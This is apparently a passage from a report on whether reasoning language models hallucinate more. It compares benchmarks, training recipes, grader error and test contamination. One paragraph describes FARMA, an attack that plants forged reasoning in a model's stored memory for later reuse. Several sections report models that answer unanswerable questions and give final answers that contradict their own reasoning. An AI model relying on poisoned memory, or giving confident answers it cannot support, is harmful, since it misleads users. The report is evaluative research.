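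In the grid, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about what it could see from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen as a flood spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same way. In chess, reasoning barely helped Opus with questions about the consequences of a move, lowering its error rate from 50% to 48%. Nearly all of its improvement came from other questions, especially those that required it to remember the position.

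Reasoning could also make a model less likely to respond that it couldn't tell. On the unanswerable terminal questions, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, and better only at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, improved on every kind of terminal question as its effort increased.

Not everyone would call a mistake about a chess position a hallucination. Fan and colleagues exclude errors of reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and count only claims that lack support in the model's training data or in the text it has been given. Many of the chess errors would not count under their definition, which would remove some of the strongest evidence in favour of reasoning models.

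### Results by task

| Task | Evidence | Difference with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | About fifty matched pairs from Jackson and colleagues | Usually more correct answers. Overall error rate lower in almost two-thirds of pairs, but some models abstained much less |
| Invented subjects | Two matched pairs from Fan and colleagues, on obscure and invented subjects together; unmatched models from Jung and Gonen | GPT-5.2 abstained more, DeepSeek less. The two reasoning models in PhantomBench often invented details |
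| Summarising | Unmatched models from Vectara | Several reasoning models did worse than the best small model on long, difficult articles. Effect of reasoning itself unknown |
| Long cited answers | Three matched pairs from Fan and colleagues | Average rate 5 to 7 points lower for two OpenAI models, 1 point higher for DeepSeek |
| Counting or calculation | Matched pairs from *HalluWorld*; DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on counting letters | Large falls in chess, and R1 counted correctly where V3 failed. More errors when predicting events in the grid |

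## Why does reasoning reduce some errors and add others?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before it answers, and its developer has trained it, largely on mathematics and programming, to make those steps useful. People often confuse these two differences from a standard model. Switching reasoning off in Claude Opus 4.6 removes the chain but leaves the effects of the training, whereas DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in both the chain and the training.

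Longer thinking usually helps a lot with problems a model can work out and a little with facts it has to recall. Reasoning training is more likely than longer thinking to make models decline to answer less often, although no experiment has cleanly isolated the training's effect.

### What extra steps can supply

A model can work through a calculation or count the Ds in DEEPSEEK step by step because the question contains everything it needs, but it can't use reasoning to work out a person's birthday if it never learned the date.

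However, reasoning steps can help a model recall a fact that it has learned but doesn't produce immediately. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave TriviaQA questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking switched off and then on, keeping the parameters the same. The two accuracy columns below are derived from their published figures.

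| Parameters (billions) | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14 | 59.1% | 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32 | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

At every size, thinking corrected at least one and a half times as many answers as it spoiled.

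The gain almost disappeared on SimpleQA, where models this small know very few of the answers. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 3.7% to 4.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 4.2% to 5.0%. This fits the idea that thinking can retrieve stored facts but can't create missing ones. The two models gained only about three percentage points on HotpotQA, less than on TriviaQA, even though HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts and so should benefit more from step-by-step work.

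### How a chain can lose the right answer

When Wang and colleagues asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model gave the correct answer, Australia, without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning chains in such cases often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The researchers conclude that the model often had the right fact but abandoned it while reasoning.

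Some answers in the table would have changed even without thinking, because the models sample their words partly at random and the two modes used slightly different sampling settings. The net gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence of thinking's effect than either column of changed answers.

Later steps can also build on an early mistake. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, describes a model that needed the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. It wrote 29 instead of 1, made three more errors of the same kind, and used the wrong remainders in later multiplications. The final answer agreed with the reasoning, so a reader who only compared the two would have found nothing wrong. In another study covered by the survey, models solving graph-colouring puzzles invented connections between points and then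 reasoned correctly about the wrong graph. Such reasoning can be very persuasive because every step after the first mistake follows logically.

There is less evidence that these early mistakes cause many of the wrong final answers. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment with a single model in which accuracy was lower when the chain contained an incorrect fact. But the experimenters only observed the incorrect facts rather than inserting them, so difficult questions may have caused both the incorrect facts and the wrong answers. The survey's one direct demonstration is an attack called FARMA, which plants forged reasoning in a model's stored memory that the model later reuses. The attack shows that a model can reuse false reasoning, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

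In one audit the survey covers, models that accepted a valid correction to a reasoning step didn't always change their final answer.

A false premise in the question may have a similar effect if the model mistakes a relevant claim for a supported one. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence for this as limited or mixed, because researchers define relevance and support differently. They propose testing it by varying relevance and support separately while keeping the questions' wording otherwise matched.

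*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* claims more broadly that reasoning has made hallucinations more frequent and harder to eliminate. The Qwen3 results don't support this for short factual questions, since thinking corrected more answers than it made worse.

### Longer chains and longer answers

The argument that more claims bring more errors applies to the answer a user receives, and a long reasoning chain can still end in a short answer. SimpleQA grades one short answer no matter how long the chain is, so a longer chain can cause an error there only if something in it changes that answer.

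The argument is stronger for long answers, but the comparisons are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, hallucinated more than selected standard models. But the models were trained differently, and some gave more detailed answers than others. When Fan and colleagues varied only Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort on legal questions, the number of claims rose, but the share that failed hardly changed.

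Extra steps in a reasoning chain can catch mistakes as well as introduce them. Suppose a chain has 50 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of introducing a mistake. If the model catches none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one remains at the end. If it catches and repairs 90% of them, the chance falls to under 10%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent. Whether a longer chain is riskier depends on how much of the extra length the model spends checking.

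The results at different reasoning budgets from AA-Omniscience, Jung and Gonen, and *HalluWorld* fit this better than a rule that more thinking causes more errors. A study of reasoning budgets in the survey by Yu and colleagues likewise found that hallucination did not rise or fall steadily. It changed partly because the model's willingness to answer changed.

### Twelve pairs of models and three ways to train them

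Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in how developers train reasoning models. They compared 12 reasoning models with standard counterparts and grouped them by training recipe:

- Some developers first fine-tune a model on examples of long reasoning, then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
- Others use reinforcement learning alone.
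- Others use only the examples, usually written by a stronger reasoning model. This is called distillation.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from memory, first for the standard model and then for the reasoning model.

| Recipe | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
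| | GLM-4-9B → Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B → Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B → RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Examples only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1 distilled | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1 distilled | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
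| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests. All three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, two of them by a lot. The distilled models got worse on average, though only slightly in some cases.

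This pattern doesn't show that the training recipe caused the differences. Yao and colleagues compared released models instead of training their own, so data, developers and training length also vary between the groups. They acknowledge this and call for more controlled experiments. The Qwen3-32B pair is one model with thinking switched off and on, so it doesn't test the effect of training.

Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean more false statements. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same few sentences until it ran out of space and never answered. Yao and colleagues call this "flaw repetition" and count it among the causes of hallucination, though a reader would see a failure to respond. They found it in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 5.6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of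 training. In another 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, the final answer didn't match the model's reasoning. Together, the two faults account for less than a quarter of even this model's errors.

Reasoning training probably doesn't add errors simply by overwriting facts. If it did, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost the most accuracy. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed almost 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM improved on both tests while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 percentage points on TriviaQA. However, average parameter change is a crude measure of forgetting.

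Calibration also differed between models. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured a model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, so agreement among these two models' answers became a less reliable sign that they were right. The gap for the distilled Qwen2.5-14B rose only slightly, to 0.127, which is close to GLM's.

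### Rewarding only correct final answers

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, blame reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. They tested models on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; HalluQA, a Chinese test; and HaluEval-QA, in which a model must pick the right answer from two. This table gives some of their scores (higher is better).

| Standard → reasoning | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
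|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1 distilled | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

The paper's NeurIPS title, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, is broader than its results support. The headline comparison uses six pairs of models but leaves out GPT-4o and o1, a pair in which o1 did better on all three tests. The scores for the small distilled models are also suspiciously low. Choosing at random between two answers would score about 50% on HaluEval-QA, so a score of 11.6% suggests that many of the responses weren't valid choices. That would mean the model failed to follow the test's format, not that it strongly preferred false answers.

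DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 in these tests but better in those by Yao and colleagues. The tests measure different abilities, such as recalling an obscure name or rejecting a popular myth. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of full training pipelines on hallucination as still disputed.

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical account. Suppose a model has a probability p of producing the correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, while anything else earns 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model gets no signal from a wrong answer and a signal of size G from a correct one. The average signal is pG and its variance is p(1 − p)G². Dividing the variance by the square of the average gives

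(1 − p)/p

which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. So on hard questions, training receives rare, large jolts and is unstable. Li and Ng add that a model must keep trying varied answers in order to find the ones that earn a reward, which raises the risk of hallucination. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

This explains why training might fail to remove a false answer. It is a weaker explanation of why false answers would become more common.

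The effect on abstention is easier to explain, because the training problems have known answers. If a question says that a train travelled for three hours and asks how far it went, but doesn't give its speed, the right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model trained only on solvable problems has never been rewarded for that kind of response, but has often been rewarded for continuing to work until it reached a number.

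*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites Song and others (2025) and Zhao and others (2025) as showing that reinforcement learning systematically makes models abstain less, even on questions that have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) is named after this kind of side effect. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that Song and others and Kirichenko and others both found reasoning models worse than standard ones at recognising and declining unanswerable questions.

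These findings concern models trained in particular ways and don't mean that reasoning itself prevents abstention. In tests by Fan and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 abstained more often with reasoning switched on. If a developer rewards abstention, a model may be able to use a longer chain of reasoning to detect that information is missing.

### Separating the training from the thinking

Testing a model with reasoning switched on and off can't show all the effects of reasoning training. If reinforcement learning has made the model less likely to abstain, it may abstain less in both modes, and the comparison will show no difference. Comparing a reasoning model with an older standard model could reveal the drop in abstentions, but it can't show whether the training, the longer thinking or something else caused it.

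According to Yu and colleagues, a convincing test would change only one thing and measure both reasoning ability and factual reliability. It would show a harmful trade-off if reasoning improved and reliability fell, each by more than its own margin chosen in advance. None of the 58 sources they checked met this standard, even when they dropped the requirements for preset margins and for reporting uncertainty. Whether the trade-off exists remains an open question, because many of the studies measured only reasoning or only reliability, or changed several things at once.

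The experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer than most to separating the effects of training from those of thinking. They tested the original Qwen3 models and also gave copies more reinforcement learning on the same factual questions, some always with thinking and others always without. The table shows average accuracy across six factual tests.

| Model | Original, no thinking | Extra training, no thinking | Original, thinking | Extra training, thinking |
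|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 22.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 26.7% | 27.6% | 27.9% |

Thinking raised accuracy by one to three percentage points, and the extra training raised it by one point or less. But the original models had already been through reasoning training, and the extra training used trivia instead of mathematics, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the earlier training affected them. It also didn't measure how often the models abstained.

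To test the claim that rewards favour answering, Yu and colleagues recommend training several copies of one base model with different, randomly assigned rewards, while keeping the data, training budget and tests the same. The tests should count unnecessary abstentions as well as hallucinations.

### Training that keeps the gains

Li and Ng propose rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if they contradict it. Training then encourages supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right.

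Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems raised its score on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark from 35.7% to 75.5%, and its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4%. FSPO also beat training on the same data with rewards only for final answers. So reasoning training can improve mathematics and factual accuracy together, at least in a small model. The method needs reliable evidence for each factual question and a classifier that correctly judges whether the evidence supports a sentence.

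Wang and colleagues use a different comparison in their 2026 method, MARGO. For each training question, the model produces six answers with thinking and two without, and each answer's reward is compared with the average for all eight. Suppose only one of the six thinking answers is right, but both direct answers are. With rewards of 1 for right and −1 for wrong, the average over the thinking answers alone is −0.67, so a wrong answer falls only 0.33 below it. Over all eight answers the average is −0.25, and the same wrong answer falls 0.75 below it. Training therefore discourages misleading reasoning more strongly when the model could have answered correctly without it.

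MARGO raised average accuracy on the six tests to 25.5% for the smaller model and 29.6% for the larger, about two percentage points above ordinary reinforcement learning with thinking. Math performance also rose slightly. The gains depended on choosing training questions where one mode clearly beat the other, and randomly chosen questions gave little improvement.

MARGO keeps the gains in reasoning and reduces some factual errors, but its reward gives the model no reason to abstain. Any response that doesn't match the reference answer gets −1, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer.

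*Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun et al., 2026) also rewards individual steps, and reports better reasoning with less hallucination. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) addresses abstention more directly. It reports that current reasoning models rarely admit ignorance, and links confident wrong answers to overthinking, including last-minute guesses. Its method aims to make models account for the limits of their knowledge when reasoning. A three-way reward that scores abstention above a wrong answer could also be added to MARGO, since it would change the scores but not how training compares the answers.

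## How far can the published rates be trusted?

DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's summarising test, but in its standard mode it gave wrong answers to 71% of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience. Both results may be accurate, because the tests measure different things. Other differences between published rates come from faults in the tests, such as wrong reference answers and grading mistakes.

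### Why models change places

The table covers three models from 2025 that appear in the March 2026 AA-Omniscience results, Vectara's results for its new articles, and HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' test of long answers with citations. GPT-5 ran in reasoning mode. DeepSeek ran in standard mode on AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, and probably on Vectara's test too.

| Model | Wrong answers from memory (AA-Omniscience) | Summaries with a hallucination (Vectara) | Long cited answers, no search (HalluHard) |
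|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | above 10% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | not far above 3.3% | 75.8% |

DeepSeek ranks last of the three models on HalluHard and AA-Omniscience but first on Vectara. Without search, HalluHard is largely a memory test because the model has to recall its sources, so it ranks these models in the same order as AA-Omniscience. Vectara supplies the article, which removes DeepSeek's disadvantage in knowledge. Its instructions also forbid inference and outside knowledge, so a model that adds a true fact from memory can fail.

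Fan and colleagues argue that summarising tests partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to use only the given text, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate.

Model rankings can also change within a single study. In the scores from HKU, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Spark 4.0 Ultra on factual accuracy (33 to 19) but lower on faithfulness (56 to 64). On HalluHard, without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5, but with search it had a higher one. Someone choosing between those two models needs to know whether search will be on.

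### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

Errors in the reference answers matter most for the best models. About 3% of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong, which is why researchers produced a cleaned-up version. GPT-5 with search missed 4.9% of the questions. If it gave the true answer wherever the reference was wrong, about three of those 4.9 points came from bad references, and its real error rate was nearer 2%. The same three points would make little difference to the rate of a model that misses half the questions.

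Ambiguous questions are harder to remove. The system that wrote AA-Omniscience's questions discarded one that asked how many kilotons a year the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity with copper at 70 cents a pound, because the question had no single clear answer. Some ambiguous or faulty questions still got through, and Artificial Analysis didn't correct them until October 2026, so all earlier scores include them.

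Google's FACTS memory test takes its answers from Wikipedia, which, as Hacks/Hackers points out, has its own limitations. Fan and colleagues add that an answer can conflict with a Wikipedia article but agree with something else in the model's training data. This matters for any test that defines hallucination relative to that data.

### Mistakes by graders

Suppose t is the true share of bad responses, s is the share of bad responses that the grader catches, and f is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The published rate is then

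t × s + (1 − t) × f

If a grader catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a model with a true error rate of 60% will have a published rate of 56%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a model with a true rate of 2% will have a published rate of 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of its flagged responses will be good. Measuring low error rates reliably therefore takes a much more accurate grader than measuring high ones.

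A grader can also make a rate too low by missing hallucinations. *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists a Vectara detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%, which means that everything it flagged was a real hallucination but it missed almost three-quarters of the hallucinated answers. Another method on the same page, RT4CHART, caught 71.8% of them with a precision of 84.5%.

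If the Vectara detector did equally badly on the company's own articles, a published rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. That figure is too rough to use as a corrected rate, because the documents are different and the listing may refer to a different version of the detector. The ranking would stay the same if the detector missed the same share of every model's errors, but it could change if some models made subtler errors.

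*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara's researchers built FaithJudge, the language-model grader behind their second leaderboard, because existing detectors had limitations. The next table compares rates from Vectara's April 2025 leaderboard, which used the company's classifier, with rates from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Model | Vectara's classifier | FaithJudge |
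|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2% | 11.9% |

The rates are between six and sixteen times as high under FaithJudge, and o3-mini drops from first of the three to last. Besides using a different grader, the FaithJudge leaderboard also covers tasks other than summarising, and its Gemini entry may be for a different version of the model. Still, these results give a reader who picked o3-mini for its 0.8% rate good reason to reconsider.

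The FaithJudge results also weaken the case that reasoning harms summaries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o, a standard model. However, R1 was one of several reasoning models that did badly on Vectara's later articles.

For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues measured how often three automated graders matched the verdicts that two postgraduates had agreed on some 120 claims:

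| Grader | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's own | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One person against the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

With so few claims, the 87.9% has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points, so the grader's lead over the other two is uncertain. The check also covered only research questions, not law or medicine. An agreement rate doesn't show which way the grader errs. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true failure rate would be about 12 points lower than the published one. If they were split evenly between false alarms and missed errors, the published rate would be about right.

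HalluHard's grader probably raises some false alarms. It can open a whole paper, but a program then selects roughly 1,500 words of evidence for it to read. If that selection leaves out the supporting sentence, the grader may fail a true claim.

Graders may also favour models from their own family. GPT-5-mini graded HalluHard and was also tested on it. Its own average rate was a poor 75.9%, and Claude had the best result, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put OpenAI's models on top. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two other models did. Artificial Analysis now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Using a single grader is less risky for AA-Omniscience than for HalluHard because the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference. For its test of long professional tasks,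 the company uses a panel of three models from different developers to reduce favouritism.

### How the questions were chosen

Testers often keep the questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. This deliberately raises the error rate and can also distort the ranking. For example, two models might each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, with no connection between which ones they get right. If the testers keep only the questions that model A failed, A's accuracy falls to zero while B's stays at 60%.

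Jackson and colleagues reduced this problem by trying their questions on models from many companies. But a model released after the filtering still has an advantage over the models used to filter, because nobody removed the questions it finds easy. This may account for some of the progress on any filtered test.

Language models also wrote many of the questions. GPT-5-mini wrote HalluHard's opening research and medical questions, and a language model wrote 50 of its 250 legal ones. Experts reviewed all the opening questions. A model might find questions in its own family's style easier to understand, but GPT-5-mini still failed on more than 92% of its cited claims in both research and medicine.

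The follow-up questions in HalluHard are a more serious obstacle to comparing models. They depend on a model's earlier answers, so two models given the same opening question then get different follow-ups. A model that gives a detailed, ambitious first answer may get harder follow-ups than one that gives a vague answer.

### Have the models seen the questions?

If a model's training data include the test questions and their answers, its score will be too high. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, it looked for signs of this by comparing 86 models' net scores on its public questions with their net scores on its private ones. The correlation was 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

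This rules out a general advantage on the public questions at that date. However, the company had just removed the 600 questions it published in 2025, so the models probably had little or no chance to train on the new public set. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two sets are equally hard. It will be a better test for contamination once it includes models trained after October 2026.

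An average over 86 models can also hide one model whose score was inflated by training on the public questions. If that training added 20 points, the average difference would move by only 0.23 points, though the model would stand out on a chart of all 86.

The check also cannot detect anything that helps a model equally on both sets. Testers have to send the private questions to a developer's servers to get answers, and the developer could in principle keep the questions. It could also train heavily on the kinds of sources the questions come from. The model would really learn that material, but its score would exaggerate how much it knows about other subjects. And since the same process produced both sets, their reference answers could have the same faults.

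### Small samples and saturated tests

At the top of Vectara's April 2025 leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% and o3-mini had 0.8%, a difference of one summary across 1,000 articles. The margin of sampling error is about half a percentage point either way, so the test could no longer separate the leaders. With the 7,700 newer articles, the margin falls to about 0.4 points for a model at 3.3%, which is small compared with the gaps between models.

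For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the net score. This is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale. Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the score depends on which questions the testers included. With 3,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 46 has a margin of error of about three points, so Claude Opus 5.5's two-point lead could easily be luck.

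HalluHard's error rates are less precise than the number of claims suggests. Fan and colleagues check up to 1,500 claims per subject. If those claims were independent, the margin of error for a model with a 30% error rate would be about 2.3 percentage points. But they come from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them were 0.2 (an invented but moderate figure), the margin would be about 4.5 points.

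A very small test can produce a ranking that is mostly noise. Martin Monperrus asked models for his own biography and counted the false facts. GPT-5-nano made no errors and the newer GPT-5.1 made two, yet GPT-5-nano had the highest average hallucination rate of any model on HalluHard. A model that gets 10% of such facts wrong still has a 12% chance of making no errors in a biography of 20 facts. Another model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus agreed was true, but it gave no biography.

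Differences in sampling settings also add some uncertainty. Artificial Analysis normally runs standard models with no random sampling and reasoning models with a moderate amount, so when it compares a model with and without reasoning, the randomness differs too. The effect is probably small, since Fan and colleagues found that their rates changed little when they varied the randomness.

### Who runs the tests

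| Test | Run by | What they build or sell | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | Comparisons of AI models | Partly public |
| Summarising leaderboard | Vectara | A hallucination detector and corrector | Private |
| HalluHard | Academic researchers in Switzerland and Germany | None of the models tested | Public |
| FACTS | Google, through Kaggle | Gemini models | Partly public |
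| SimpleQA | OpenAI, which published it for anyone to run | GPT models | Public |
| PersonQA | OpenAI | GPT and o-series models | Unpublished |

Vectara has the most direct commercial interest in the results. The post announcing its new leaderboard ends by recommending its detector and corrector to companies with a hallucination problem, and high rates make that problem look more urgent. The April 2025 leaderboard also ranked one of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fourth, with a rate of 0.9%. The company could have used the same classifier to improve the model and to grade it. Google has a similar interest, since a Gemini model leads its FACTS ranking.

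These interests don't make the results false. Vectara published rates above 10% for several of the best-known models, and OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA (33% versus 16%). But outsiders can rerun HalluHard or SimpleQA and dispute individual verdicts, which they can't do for PersonQA. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in April 2025 that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared only a brief description of the test. He also doubted that the increase deserved the dozens of headlines it received. Without knowing the number of questions or the grading rules, readers can't judge how much of the increase to believe.

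### What the rates mean for ordinary use

Most of these tests are deliberately hard, so their rates are much higher than a typical user would see. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. On these prompts, GPT-5 with reasoning made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses.

| Test of GPT-5 | Rate | Share of what | Information supplied |
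|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, well-documented topics | about 1% | Claims | None |
| Prompts like ChatGPT's traffic | 4.8% | Responses | Web search |
| Vectara's new articles | above 10% | Summaries | The article |
| AA-Omniscience | 49% | Questions | None |
| HalluHard | 64.8% | Cited claims, and whole responses for programming | None |

The highest of these rates is about 65 times the lowest. (The LongFact figure is for the GPT-5 family, and the others are for GPT-5 with reasoning.) The rates differ partly because they count different things. The ChatGPT figure counts all responses, including those to requests that involve few facts, and it leaves out minor errors. HalluHard counts only claims with a citation, and one wrong page number in a legal citation is enough for a claim to fail. The difficulty of the questions probably accounts for more of the range.

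A low error rate in everyday use and a high one on a benchmark can both be correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of users' questions are as hard as the benchmark's, and a model gets half of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 4.4%, and more than half of its errors come from the hard 5%. A lawyer who asks mainly about obscure cases should expect an error rate much closer to the benchmark's than to the average for all users.

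Even at the everyday rate of 4.8%, someone who gets 20 responses a day has a 63% chance of receiving at least one with a major error, assuming errors are independent. OpenAI ran this test on its own traffic, so outsiders can't repeat it.

To interpret a published hallucination rate, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting, whether it had search, and the date of the test
- what counts as an error, and what the testers divided by, including how they treated abstentions and partial answers
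- where the questions came from, whether the testers filtered them using models' mistakes, and whether they are public
- how many questions or claims the testers checked, and from how many separate conversations
- how often the grader misses real errors and how often it flags correct answers, on the same kind of material
- who ran the test, and what they sell
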